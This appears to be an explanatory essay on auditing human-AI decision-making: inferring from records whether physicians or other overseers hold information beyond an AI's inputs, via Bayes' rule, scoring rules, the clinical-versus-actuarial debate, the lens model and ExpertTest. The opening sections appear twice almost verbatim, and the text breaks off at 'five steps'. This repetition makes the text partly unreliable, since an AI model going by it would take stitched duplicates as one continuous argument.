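# Inferring what human overseers know from their decisions when auditing AI assistance

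## What an auditor sees and what has to be inferred

Hospitals, courts and lenders often use AI systems to advise a person, the overseer, who makes or approves the final decision and may depart from the AI's output. One reason to have an overseer is that people may know relevant things that the system does not, such as what a patient mentioned in conversation or how a loan applicant explained a gap in their income. Whether the overseers in a particular hospital or bank do know such things, and whether it makes any difference, is an empirical question. An auditor trying to answer it has the recorded data, the decisions and the outcomes, but no access to what the overseers were thinking. The auditor therefore has to infer what the overseers knew from their decisions, using tools mostly from statistics and decision theory.

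### A physician, a risk score and a patient

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines a case that shows the difficulty well. A physician in an emergency department has to decide whether to admit a patient with acute gastrointestinal bleeding or send them home. The cause of the bleeding is often hard to tell at this stage, and the definitive examinations are invasive and costly. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine inputs (including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted) into a whole number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score is simple arithmetic, but like a more elaborate AI system, it turns recorded features into an estimate of risk.

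The physician can also talk to the patient and ask about blood thinners. These drugs raise the risk of severe bleeding, but the score doesn't include them, and a patient who has had little contact with the health system may have no record of taking them.

An auditor later sees the nine inputs, the decision and what happened next. Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. They then treated each admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome. All audits of this kind take some such step, in which the auditor treats what the physician did as a statement about risk. The nine inputs don't show whether the physician asked about blood thinners or how the answer affected the decision.

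The following notation covers this case and others like it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the emergency room | Does the auditor have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Recorded features | The nine inputs to the score | Yes |
| U | Private information: anything relevant to the outcome that the overseer has and X lacks | The patient takes blood thinners | No |
| A | The AI's output | The score, or a recommendation that follows from it | Yes |
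| D | The overseer's decision | 1 for admit, 0 for discharge | Yes |
| Y | The outcome | 1 for an adverse outcome, 0 for none | Often, but sometimes only for some decisions |
| S(D, Y) | The payoff from decision D when the outcome is Y | The cost of a missed bleed or a needless admission | No, the auditor has to assume one |

Some overseers make a first decision, D₁, before seeing the AI's output and a final decision, D₂, after seeing it. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. Many files record only a single decision, D, and don't show how much the overseer had already relied on A.

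Alur and colleagues model the outcome Y as an unknown function of X and U, plus noise, and the decision D as another unknown function of X and U, plus its own noise. An auditor looking for private information is looking for a U that affects both Y and D.

### From a belief to a decision

Take an invented group of 100 patients who all have the same nine inputs, 20 of whom will have an adverse outcome. Ten of those 20 take blood thinners, and so do ten of the other 80. Before asking, the physician can only put each patient's risk at 20%. After a "yes" the risk is 10 in 20, or 50%. After a "no" it is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. These revised probabilities are posterior beliefs, and Bayes' rule gives them in general:

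Pr(Y = 1 | X, U) = Pr(U | Y = 1, X) × Pr(Y = 1 | X) / Pr(U | X)

For a patient on blood thinners that is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.5.

A belief does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may differ in cost. The classic treatment in medicine is the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not, the physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

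P* = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Suppose the loss is 3 units for sending home a patient who then has an adverse outcome, 1 for a needless admission, and 0 for a correct decision. Then B/H is 3 and the threshold is 25%. Based on the recorded features alone, all 100 patients have a 20% risk, so all are sent home, and the total loss is 60. A physician who asks about blood thinners admits the 20 patients who take them and discharges the other 80. This results in ten needless admissions and ten missed cases, for a total loss of 40.

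The threshold depends on the physician or institution as much as on the disease. A physician who regards a missed case as nine times worse than a needless admission has a threshold of 10% and admits all 100 patients, whatever they answer. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula double-counts when doctors define a disease by the same events that treatment should prevent, because those events enter both the probability and the payoff. The same problem can arise when an auditor applies the formula to hospital admissions, because "adverse outcome" here includes events that a good admission might prevent.

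A yes-or-no decision shows only which side of the threshold a belief fell on, so a physician who is 50% sure and one who is 95% sure can leave the same record. An auditor learns more when overseers state a probability, provided they have a reason to state it honestly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this incentive problem with a meteorologist who states a probability p of rain and earns p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not.

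## What an auditor sees and what has to be inferred

Hospitals, courts and lenders often use AI systems to advise a person, the overseer, who makes or approves the final decision and may depart from the AI's output. One reason to have an overseer is that people may know relevant things the system does not, such as what a patient mentioned in conversation or how a loan applicant explained a gap in their income. Whether the overseers in a particular hospital or bank know such things, and whether it makes any difference, is an empirical question. An auditor trying to answer it has the recorded data, the decisions and the outcomes, but can't see what the overseers were thinking. The auditor therefore has to infer what the overseers knew from their decisions, using tools that come mostly from statistics and decision theory.

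### A physician, a risk score and a patient

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines a setting that illustrates the difficulty. A patient arrives at an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and the physician must decide whether to admit them or send them home. The cause of the bleeding is often hard to tell at first, and the definitive examinations are invasive and costly. A standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine inputs, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, into a whole number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score is simple arithmetic, but it plays the same role as a more elaborate AI system would, turning recorded features into an estimate of risk.

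The physician can also talk to the patient and ask, for example, about blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding. The score leaves them out, and a patient who has had little contact with the health system may have no record of taking them.

An auditor later sees the nine inputs, the decision and what happened next in the file. For 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018, Alur and colleagues counted an adverse outcome if the patient needed an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. They treated each admission as a prediction that one of these things would happen. Every audit of this kind similarly interprets the physician's action as a statement about risk. The file doesn't show whether the physician asked about blood thinners, or how the answer affected the decision.

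The following notation covers this case and others like it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the emergency room | Does the auditor have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Recorded features | The nine inputs to the score | Yes |
| U | Private information: anything relevant to the outcome that the overseer has and X lacks | The patient takes blood thinners | No |
| A | The AI's output | The score, or a recommendation that follows from it | Yes |
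| D | The overseer's decision | 1 for admit, 0 for discharge | Yes |
| Y | The outcome | 1 for an adverse outcome, 0 for none | Often, but sometimes only for some decisions |
| S(D, Y) | The payoff from decision D when the outcome is Y | The cost of a missed case or a needless admission | No, the auditor has to assume one |

Some overseers decide twice, making a first decision (D₁) before seeing the AI's output and a final decision (D₂) after. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. If the file contains only one decision, D, the auditor may not know how much the overseer had already relied on A.

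Alur and colleagues model the outcome Y and the decision D as two unknown functions of X and U, each with its own noise. An auditor who wants to detect private information is looking for a U that affects both Y and D.

### From a belief to a decision

Take an invented group of 100 patients who all have the same nine inputs, 20 of whom will have an adverse outcome. Ten of those 20 take blood thinners, and so do ten of the other 80. Before asking, the physician can only put each patient's risk at 20%. After a "yes" the risk is 10 in 20, or 50%. After a "no" it is 10 in 80, or 12.5%. These revised probabilities are posterior beliefs, and Bayes' rule gives them in general:

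Pr(Y = 1 | X, U) = Pr(U | Y = 1, X) × Pr(Y = 1 | X) / Pr(U | X)

For a patient on blood thinners that is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 0.5.

A belief does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may differ in cost. The classic treatment in medicine is the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate. If B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the net harm of treating someone who does not, the physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the decision threshold

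t = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Suppose that sending home a patient who later has an adverse outcome carries a loss of 3, a needless admission carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry none. Then B/H is 3 and the threshold is 25%. Based on the recorded features alone, all 100 patients have a 20% risk of an adverse outcome, so they all go home and the total loss is 60. A physician who asks about blood thinners admits the 20 patients who take them and discharges the other 80. This results in ten needless admissions and ten missed cases, for a total loss of 40.

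The threshold reflects the values of the person or institution as well as the facts of the disease. A physician who regards a missed case as nine times worse than a needless admission has a threshold of 10% and admits all 100 patients whatever they answer. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula double-counts when doctors define a disease by the same events that treatment should prevent, since those events then enter both the probability and the payoff. This warning matters for an auditor who applies the formula to hospital admissions, because "adverse outcome" here includes events that a good admission might prevent.

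A yes-or-no decision shows only whether the overseer's belief was above or below the threshold, so a physician who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 95% look the same in the file. Auditors learn more when overseers state a probability, provided the overseers have a reason to state it honestly. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates the problem with a meteorologist who states a probability p of rain and earns p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. A meteorologist who believes the chance is 70% expects to earn 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%, and will therefore exaggerate.

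A scoring rule is proper if people maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe. The quadratic rule, which penalises the squared gap between the report and the outcome, is proper. Under this rule, the same meteorologist expects a penalty of 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for the exaggerated one. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deepfake videos and replaces the original measure, mean absolute error, with the quadratic score because absolute error rewards the same exaggeration as the meteorologist's first contract.

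### What one quantity adds to another

Fisher (1922) called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample "provides any additional information" about the parameter being estimated. In ten coin tosses, for example, the number of heads is sufficient for estimating the coin's bias, because the order of the heads adds no information. Auditors apply the idea to outcomes. A summary of some data is sufficient if, once you know the summary, the full data tell you nothing more about the outcome Y. The Glasgow-Blatchford score combines nine inputs into one number. If it were sufficient, two patients with a score of 4 would face the same risk, whether the points came from low haemoglobin or from something else.

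The more general notion is conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third when, as *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) defines it, the distribution of the first given the other two depends only on the third. For decisions and outcomes the statement is

Y ⊥ D | X

which means that an auditor who already has X learns nothing about the outcome from the decision. Suppose 100 patients have worrying features and a 60% risk, while another 100 have reassuring features and a 10% risk. A physician who goes by the features alone, with some randomness, admits 90 of the first group and 20 of the second. Over all 200 patients, 51% of those admitted have an adverse outcome against 16% of those discharged, which might look like insight. Within each group, though, admitted and discharged patients run the same risk, so the decision adds nothing to X.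 Compare the physician who asked about blood thinners. Those 100 patients had identical features, and the risk was 50% among the admitted and 12.5% among the discharged.

*Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) expresses sufficiency as a statement of this form, in which the score A is sufficient for X if Y ⊥ X | A. Auditors can choose the conditioning set, which is whatever comes after the bar, and their choice determines what they test. If they condition on X, they test whether the physician adds something to every algorithm that could be built from the nine inputs. Conditioning on A tests only whether the physician adds something to this particular score, which a physician could do without any private information, for example by making more careful use of the haemoglobin result than the score does.

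### Outcomes that the auditor never sees

All of this assumes that the auditor knows Y, but the decision often determines whether anyone learns it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge has released the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem in small-scale lending, where repayment data exist only for the loans that officers approved. If officers approve 70 of 100 applicants and 7 default, the default rate with all 100 approved could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

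Private information makes these selective labels harder to handle. An officer may have refused an applicant for a good reason that nobody wrote down, and then approved applicants with the same features are a poor guide to the refused ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still treats the combination of private information and selective labels as an open problem and, without further assumptions, obtains only partial answers for the case it studies. The problem is milder in the emergency room, because a specialist rather than the emergency physician usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent intervention, and the hospitals' records show which discharged patients came back.

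### The assumption that makes decisions readable

To infer U from D, auditors rely on the idea, stated by Guo and colleagues, that information people use "should eventually reveal itself through variation in their decisions". A physician who considers whether patients take blood thinners will treat some patients differently from others with the same nine inputs. Over enough patients, those differences correlate with outcomes, and the auditor can detect the pattern without learning that blood thinners explain it.

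The wording covers only information that people use, which may be less than they have. The physician with the 10% threshold admits everyone, so those decisions don't show that the physician asked. Some variation in decisions also doesn't reflect information. Alur and colleagues cite a study in which judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. Such variation is part of the noise in D, and an auditor can distinguish it from knowledge only by checking it against outcomes.

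The assumption appeals to auditors partly because they have little other evidence. In the European Union, *Article 12* of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, from December 2027 for one list of systems and August 2028 for another. For certain systems that check people against a reference database, the minimum log covers the time of use, the database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, but not their reasons for accepting it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current logs as mostly inputs, outputs, timestamps, errors and similar data, and proposes also recording oversight checkpoints and who owns the final decision. These additions would help an auditor establish that a review took place, but the auditor would still have to infer what the reviewer noticed.

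As D'Amour points out, an auditor can run an AI system again on old cases and usually knows exactly what went into it. There is no way to test what a loan officer would have decided on last year's applications without the AI's advice, and she may have relied on "intangibles" that no file contains. Her past decisions are the closest available substitute for that test.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

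If D still helps to predict Y once X is fixed, the overseer knows something beyond X. Alur and colleagues found strong evidence of that in their emergency-room data.

The value of the extra knowledge depends on the payoff. In the invented group of 100 patients, knowing about blood thinners reduced the total loss by 20 units when a missed case counted as three times as bad as a needless admission. When a missed case counts as nine times as bad, the knowledge does not reduce the loss, because the best choice is to admit everyone with or without it.

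An overseer's decisions can reveal knowledge that the overseer doesn't use well. A physician with the original costs might admit every patient on blood thinners and then, out of general unease, a random half of the others. The physician's knowledge would still be visible, because 25% of the admitted patients would have an adverse outcome, against 12.5% of the discharged. But the total cost would be 60, the same as for a physician who never asked about blood thinners and sent everyone home.

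A human-AI pair achieves complementary performance when it does better than either the human or the AI alone. Alur and colleagues regard extra human knowledge as necessary for this, but success also depends on whether anyone can build that knowledge into the joint decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) starts instead from what the AI adds to the human's knowledge, and splits the benefit of AI assistance into the value of that addition and a penalty for using it badly. A physician who learns about the blood thinners but follows the score anyway gets the same result as the score alone, with all 100 patients sent home at a cost of 60.

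## Why comparing accuracy does not show what the human knows

Scoring the overseer and the model on the same cases is an obvious first step for an auditor, but it shows only which one predicts better. Psychologists made such comparisons for much of the twentieth century, in what became the clinical-versus-actuarial debate. A clinical prediction is one that a person makes informally, in their head, and an actuarial prediction comes from a formula or table based on past frequencies. The actuarial predictions were nearly always at least as good. This is one of the firmest results in social science, but a person who predicts worse than a formula can still know things that the formula leaves out.

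### Clinicians against formulas

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparisons back to a 1928 report on parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reports that two of them were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the count, and 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure, against 69% for the count. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses a cut-off of ten favourable facts and gives the count's accuracy as 86% for success and 51% for failure. The two accounts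 presumably use different cut-offs, which changes the mix of mistakes. The psychiatrists could also answer "doubtful", while the count covered everyone.

Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, found between 16 and 20 such studies, depending on how strictly one judges their relevance. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. Grove and Meehl later rescored the exception as a tie because of a fault in its statistics. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's original passage, in which he adds that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from a major psychosis, and declines to make a stronger generalisation.

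One of these studies, by Theodore Sarbin, followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into a two-variable equation. The counsellors had both numbers, plus an interviewer's notes, several more tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview of their own. The counsellors' forecasts correlated 0.69 with first-term grades among the women and 0.35 among the men, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for the equation. Meehl saw no significant difference here, whereas Grove and Meehl call the gap among the men significant. Either way, the extra material gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

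By 1989, when Dawes, Faust and Meehl published *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, researchers had made nearly 100 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, and the formula had equalled or beaten the clinician in virtually all of them. They held that a fair comparison gives both the same data and tests the formula on cases that weren't used to build it. In one of their examples, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians and trainees to tell psychosis from neurosis using 861 patients' personality questionnaires. A rule that added and subtracted five scale scores was right 70% of the time. The clinicians averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

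A meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues put 136 studies of health and human behaviour, containing 617 separate comparisons, on a common scale. In an early summary of the results, Grove and Meehl took the median difference within each study and counted it as decisive if it was at least 0.1 in standardised units, which is about the gap between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. They found that 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, the full version published in 2000, gives these counts as 63, 65 and 8, and puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%. Training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured the clinician had nothing obvious in common.

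*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) compared mental health practitioners with statistical formulas. In its strictest sample of 48 comparisons, the formula was more accurate in 52%, the two were about equal in 38%, and the practitioner was more accurate in 10%. Using the formula improved accuracy by an average of 13%.

Robert Holt, a psychologist who defended clinical judgement and argued with Meehl for decades, complained that many studies tested clinicians under poor conditions, asking them for global forecasts of outcomes they had never had a chance to study. Meehl had conceded part of this in 1954. Little was known about the skill of the clinicians in his studies, and only five studies reported each clinician's results separately, so a consistently good clinician could have been hidden in the average. Some formulas also had an unfair advantage because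 they were fitted to the same people whose outcomes they predicted, although eight others used weights chosen by judgement or another inefficient method.

A later reply bears more directly on private information. Westen and Weinberger (2004), in *When Clinical Description Becomes Statistical Prediction*, argue that clinicians can be good observers of patients without being good at combining their observations into a forecast. Older studies offer some support for this. In one that Meehl describes, skilled readers of social-work interviews rated several fairly complex factors in each case. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.62 with how much the client later improved, and 0.52 in a new sample of 47. When the same readers forecast improvement directly from the same interviews, their forecasts had no validity. Hillel Einhorn reported something similar in 1972 for pathologists who examined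 biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict survival, but the features they had coded did when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

An auditor who had only the overall forecasts would have judged these experts useless, though they had picked up information that predicted the outcome. Some of the formulas in the debate even succeeded because they used information that experts had picked up. A 1941 scale for predicting recovery after electroshock therapy used 30 ratings of the kind psychiatrists made in ordinary work, several of them highly interpretive. When weighted by the number of patients in each outcome group, Grove and Meehl's figures give about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatric staff.

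### Why the formula wins on average

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition once one accepts the terms of the contest. Suppose that everyone has to predict from the same recorded features, and that the auditor scores them by their average penalty. Let L(p, y) be the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. Group the N cases by their features, with n_x cases in group x, and let q_x be the share of that group with outcome 1. The average penalty is then

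Σₓ (n_x/N) × [q_x L(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) L(p(x), 0)]

Each group contributes its own term, so the best prediction for a group depends only on the rate q_x and the penalty. Under the quadratic penalty, the best prediction is q_x. A statistician with good estimates of these rates can therefore hardly do worse than anyone who has the same features and is scored by the same rule. Formulas used in practice can still fail, as Recht points out, when data are missing or the population changes faster than anyone updates the rates.

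The derivation gives everyone with the same features the same prediction, p(x). An overseer with private information would give some of these people different predictions, because doing so can improve accuracy. In the invented group of 100 emergency patients, a formula that gives everyone the average risk of 20% has an average quadratic penalty of 0.16. A physician who asks about blood thinners and correctly reports 50% for the 20 patients who take them and 12.5% for the rest lowers the penalty to 0.1375.

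Suppose the physician asks the same question but overreacts to the answers, reporting 90% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no". The average penalty rises to 0.174, which is worse than the formula's. On accuracy alone, this physician seems to know less than the nine inputs show, but an auditor could bring the penalty back down to 0.1375 by replacing each of the two reports with the outcome rate among patients given that report.

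Alur and colleagues give a version in which rescaling the expert's forecasts doesn't close the gap. The outcome is X + U plus noise, and an algorithm given only X predicts X. One expert sees both X and U but registers only their signs, and predicts sign(X) + sign(U) plus noise of their own. Another expert predicts sign(X) plus noise. For some natural distributions, the algorithm is more accurate than the expert who uses U, even after the best linear correction of that expert's forecasts. Those forecasts can still improve any algorithm built on X because they contain information about U, whereas the other expert's forecasts add nothing.

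Most studies in the debate gave clinicians more data than the formula, and none gave them less. Grove and Meehl argue that if clinicians are still less accurate, a lack of information can't explain it. This is a sound defence of the formula, but it doesn't show that the extra data were worthless. A counsellor may learn something useful in an interview but give it so much weight that their predictions become less accurate. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had interview data.

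### The broken leg

The standard example of useful private information comes from Meehl. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero. The table has no column for broken legs, which are too rare for a statistician to have estimated their effect.

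Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but argued that once a clinician has turned the observation into a prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially". If a clinician insists that a case is different, one should check how often the clinician's past claims of this kind were right. If the table has the better record, one should ignore the clinician, and so "always the actuary will have the final word".

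Meehl's check can miss what a person knows, as an invented example shows. Over 100 Fridays, Glotz goes to the cinema 90 times. The table predicts that he will go every time, so it is right on 90 Fridays. A colleague predicts that Glotz will stay at home on ten Fridays and go on the rest. On two of those ten, the colleague knows that Glotz has a broken leg, and Glotz does stay at home. On the other eight, the colleague relies on a cough or a tired look, and Glotz stays at home only once. The colleague is therefore right on three of the ten Fridays where the predictions differ, and the table is right on seven. Over all 100 Fridays, the colleague is right on 86. By Meehl's check, one should ignore the colleague, even when Glotz has a broken leg.

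Yet Glotz stays at home on 30% of the Fridays when the colleague predicts it, and on about 8% of the others, so the colleague's predictions carry information that the table lacks. This information doesn't help with a simple bet on whether Glotz will go, because he is more likely to go than not, whatever the colleague predicts. It would help someone deciding whether to buy him a non-refundable ticket that is worth the price only if he is at least 80% likely to turn up. And if the colleague reported only broken legs, the table and the colleague together would be right on 92 Fridays.

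Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians in practice, like the colleague, see too many exceptions. Camerer and Johnson (1991) focused on the same problem in a paper subtitled "How can experts know so much and predict so badly?" They argued that experts, unlike a simple regression, search for rare but highly diagnostic cues and reason about how cues combine. But a rare cue can improve average accuracy only a little, even when the expert reads it perfectly, and the habit of looking for special circumstances introduces errors into ordinary cases. This kind of expertise therefore has little visible effect on an average score, and may lower it.

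### Models of the people who decide

Researchers in the same literature have also fitted linear regressions that predict an expert's past judgements from the recorded features. Such a regression tends to predict outcomes better than the expert does, even though it is fitted without any outcome data. Psychologists call replacing the expert with this regression "judgemental bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical method of resampling data. Economists have since compared bail judges with models of the judges' own decisions in much the same way.

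*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected several examples of models that predicted outcomes better than the people they were modeled on. Goldberg's clinicians had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis, and models of those clinicians averaged 0.31. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated 0.19 with later faculty ratings of the students, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. The Oregon correlations cover only applicants who enrolled, which probably makes both lower.

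The usual explanation for why a model of an expert can do better than the expert is that people are inconsistent. A tired committee member gives an application a lower mark than they would have in the morning, and the regression averages out such lapses. It also discards every other part of the judgement that the recorded features do not predict, including anything the member knew privately. If the model does better, the discarded part contained more noise than knowledge, but it may still have contained some knowledge.

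Bootstrapping also does not show that experts weight the recorded features well. In Dawes's admissions example, models with randomly chosen weights of the right sign averaged 0.39 and a model with equal weights reached 0.48, both far better than the model of the committee.

### The lens model equation

An auditor can test whether the discarded part holds any knowledge by comparing it with the part of the outcome that the recorded features also fail to predict. The lens model equation makes this comparison. It grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured people as seeing the world through a lens of imperfect cues, and Ledyard Tucker gave it its usual form in 1964.

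Let D be the overseer's numerical forecast and Y the outcome, both rescaled to have a variance of 1. Fit two linear regressions on the same recorded features and the same cases, one to predict Y and one to predict D. Each variable then splits into a fitted part and a residual:

Y = Ŷ + e_Y and D = D̂ + e_D

Re, the correlation between Y and Ŷ, measures how well the features predict the outcome. Rs, the correlation between D and D̂, measures how closely the overseer follows a linear rule. G is the correlation between the fitted values Ŷ and D̂, and C is the correlation between the residuals Y − Ŷ and D − D̂.

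Because the variables have a variance of 1, the overseer's accuracy r is just the covariance of Y and D. Multiplying out the two sums gives four covariances. Two of them pair a fitted part with a residual, and both are zero, since a least-squares residual is uncorrelated with any linear combination of the features. That leaves the covariance of the fitted parts and the covariance of the residuals. The fitted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the residuals have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²), so

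r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first term is the accuracy that comes from using the recorded features linearly, and the second is the accuracy from everything else. C is also the partial correlation between D and Y given the features, so it is zero exactly when D has a coefficient of zero in a regression of Y on the features and D. C therefore measures private information, and it predates most of the tests auditors now use.

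Suppose Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0.2. The first term is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378 and the second is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.114, so their sum is about 0.49. The auditor can calculate the accuracy of three other forecasts from the same numbers.

| Forecast | Formula | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²) | 0.49 |
| A linear model of the overseer | G·Re | 0.54 |
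| A linear model of the outcome | Re | 0.60 |
| The model of the outcome plus the overseer's residual | √(Re² + C²(1 − Re²)) | 0.62 |

The overseer is much less accurate than the model of the outcome, and less accurate even than a model of their own judgements. But adding their residual to the outcome model still raises its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.62. If the other values stayed the same, C would have to reach about 0.39 for the overseer to match the outcome model alone. At any value of C between zero and about 0.39, the overseer is less accurate than the model but can still improve its predictions.

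A second overseer has the same G and follows the features more consistently (Rs = 0.91), but has a C of zero. This person's accuracy is also 0.49. Scoring the two overseers against the model would give identical results, although the model gains nothing linearly from the more consistent one.

The improvement from 0.60 to 0.62 may also understate what the first overseer knows. Suppose only a quarter of the variance in their residual reflects private information and the rest is noise. For C to be 0.2, the private information alone must correlate 0.4 with what the model misses. Extracting that information, perhaps by asking the overseer to record it separately, could raise the model's accuracy to 0.68.

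Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, used much the same decomposition to isolate what managers contributed to five kinds of business forecast. Combining the model with the manager always beat either alone, and on average explained 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two. The size of the gain would depend on the setting, and a small one is easy to miss. An auditor needs roughly 200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a C of 0.2 at the 5% significance level.

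### What else can make C positive

The main objection to reading C as private information is that the two regressions are linear and people's decisions need not be. Imagine that a third of patients have low blood pressure, a third normal and a third high, and that the risk of an adverse outcome is 40% at either extreme and 10% in the middle. The best straight line through these risks is flat, so the linear model gives blood pressure no weight. If a physician admits everyone at the extremes and nobody in the middle, the regression that predicts D gives it no weight either. All of the physician's skill is then in the residuals, and C is 0.31, even though the physician used only the blood pressure recorded in the file.

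Psychologists who used the lens model often read C as a sign that people combined cues non-linearly. That reading is natural in a laboratory task where the experimenter supplies every cue. In a hospital, C also reflects information from outside the file and any recorded feature that the auditor left out of the regressions.

A positive C shows that the overseer's decisions add something to linear models of the chosen features, which could be information from outside those features or a nonlinear pattern within them. The auditor can narrow the possibilities by using more flexible models. If the models allow a separate rate for each level of blood pressure, they predict the physician's decisions fully, and nothing remains to correlate with the outcome. With nine inputs that might interact, it is harder to be sure that the models have captured every pattern. Alur and colleagues avoid specifying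 a model by using a permutation test, which swaps decisions between patients with nearly identical features.

What counts as private also changes with the recorded features. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl described machine reading of printed characters as barely functional, whereas language models can now process detailed electronic health records. No formula in Meehl's studies would have included a physician's free-text remark about blood thinners in X. An auditor today could include it, and some of what once looked like intuition would become an ordinary feature.

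### Who should decide alone

If a hospital has to hand a decision entirely to the physician or entirely to the score, comparing their average results is the right way to choose, as long as both face the same cases and the measure reflects how serious different mistakes are. The evidence since Burgess strongly supports choosing the formula in many such cases. The philosophers Bishop and Trout even recommend that experts sometimes hand their caseload to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old.

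Clinicians often answered that they used both methods, so there was no need to choose. Grove and Meehl dismiss this as a plausible-sounding compromise that avoids the practical issue, because someone deciding about an applicant or a prisoner still has to combine the facts in one way or another. Letting people adjust a formula's prediction also has a poor record. Meehl describes a study of 543 college freshmen in which counsellors who knew the actuarial prediction tended to be slightly less accurate than the prediction, although the difference was of borderline significance.

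But a formula can take the human's judgement as one of its inputs. Jack Sawyer, reviewing the debate in 1966, called this mechanical synthesis. Its value depends on what the judgement adds to the formula's other inputs, which the human's accuracy alone doesn't show. Alur and colleagues report that emergency physicians' decisions added information to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, even though the physicians were arguably less accurate than the score itself. A hospital that automated admissions based on accuracy alone would lose that information.

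## Testing whether decisions carry information the AI lacks

An auditor can avoid the ambiguity of the lens model's C by comparing cases with the same recorded features. No formula based on those features, linear or otherwise, could tell two such patients apart, but a physician might admit one and send the other home. If the admitted patient was the one who needed admission, the physician may have known something or been lucky, but luck should even out over many such pairs.

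ExpertTest, which Alur and colleagues proposed in 2023, turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is Y ⊥ D | X, meaning that the decisions D add no information about the outcome Y beyond the recorded features X.

### Swapping decisions within matched pairs

Suppose two patients both have features x, with outcomes y₁ and y₂ and decisions d₁ and d₂. If the null hypothesis is true and the cases are independent, the probability of these outcomes and decisions is

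Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(d₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x) × Pr(d₂ | x)

Swapping d₁ and d₂ only reorders the factors, so the swapped file is exactly as likely as the real one. The auditor doesn't need to know how often physicians admit patients like these, because the same rates appear in both products. But if the physicians do have private information, swapping will tend to make the decisions fit the outcomes worse.

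The procedure has five steps.

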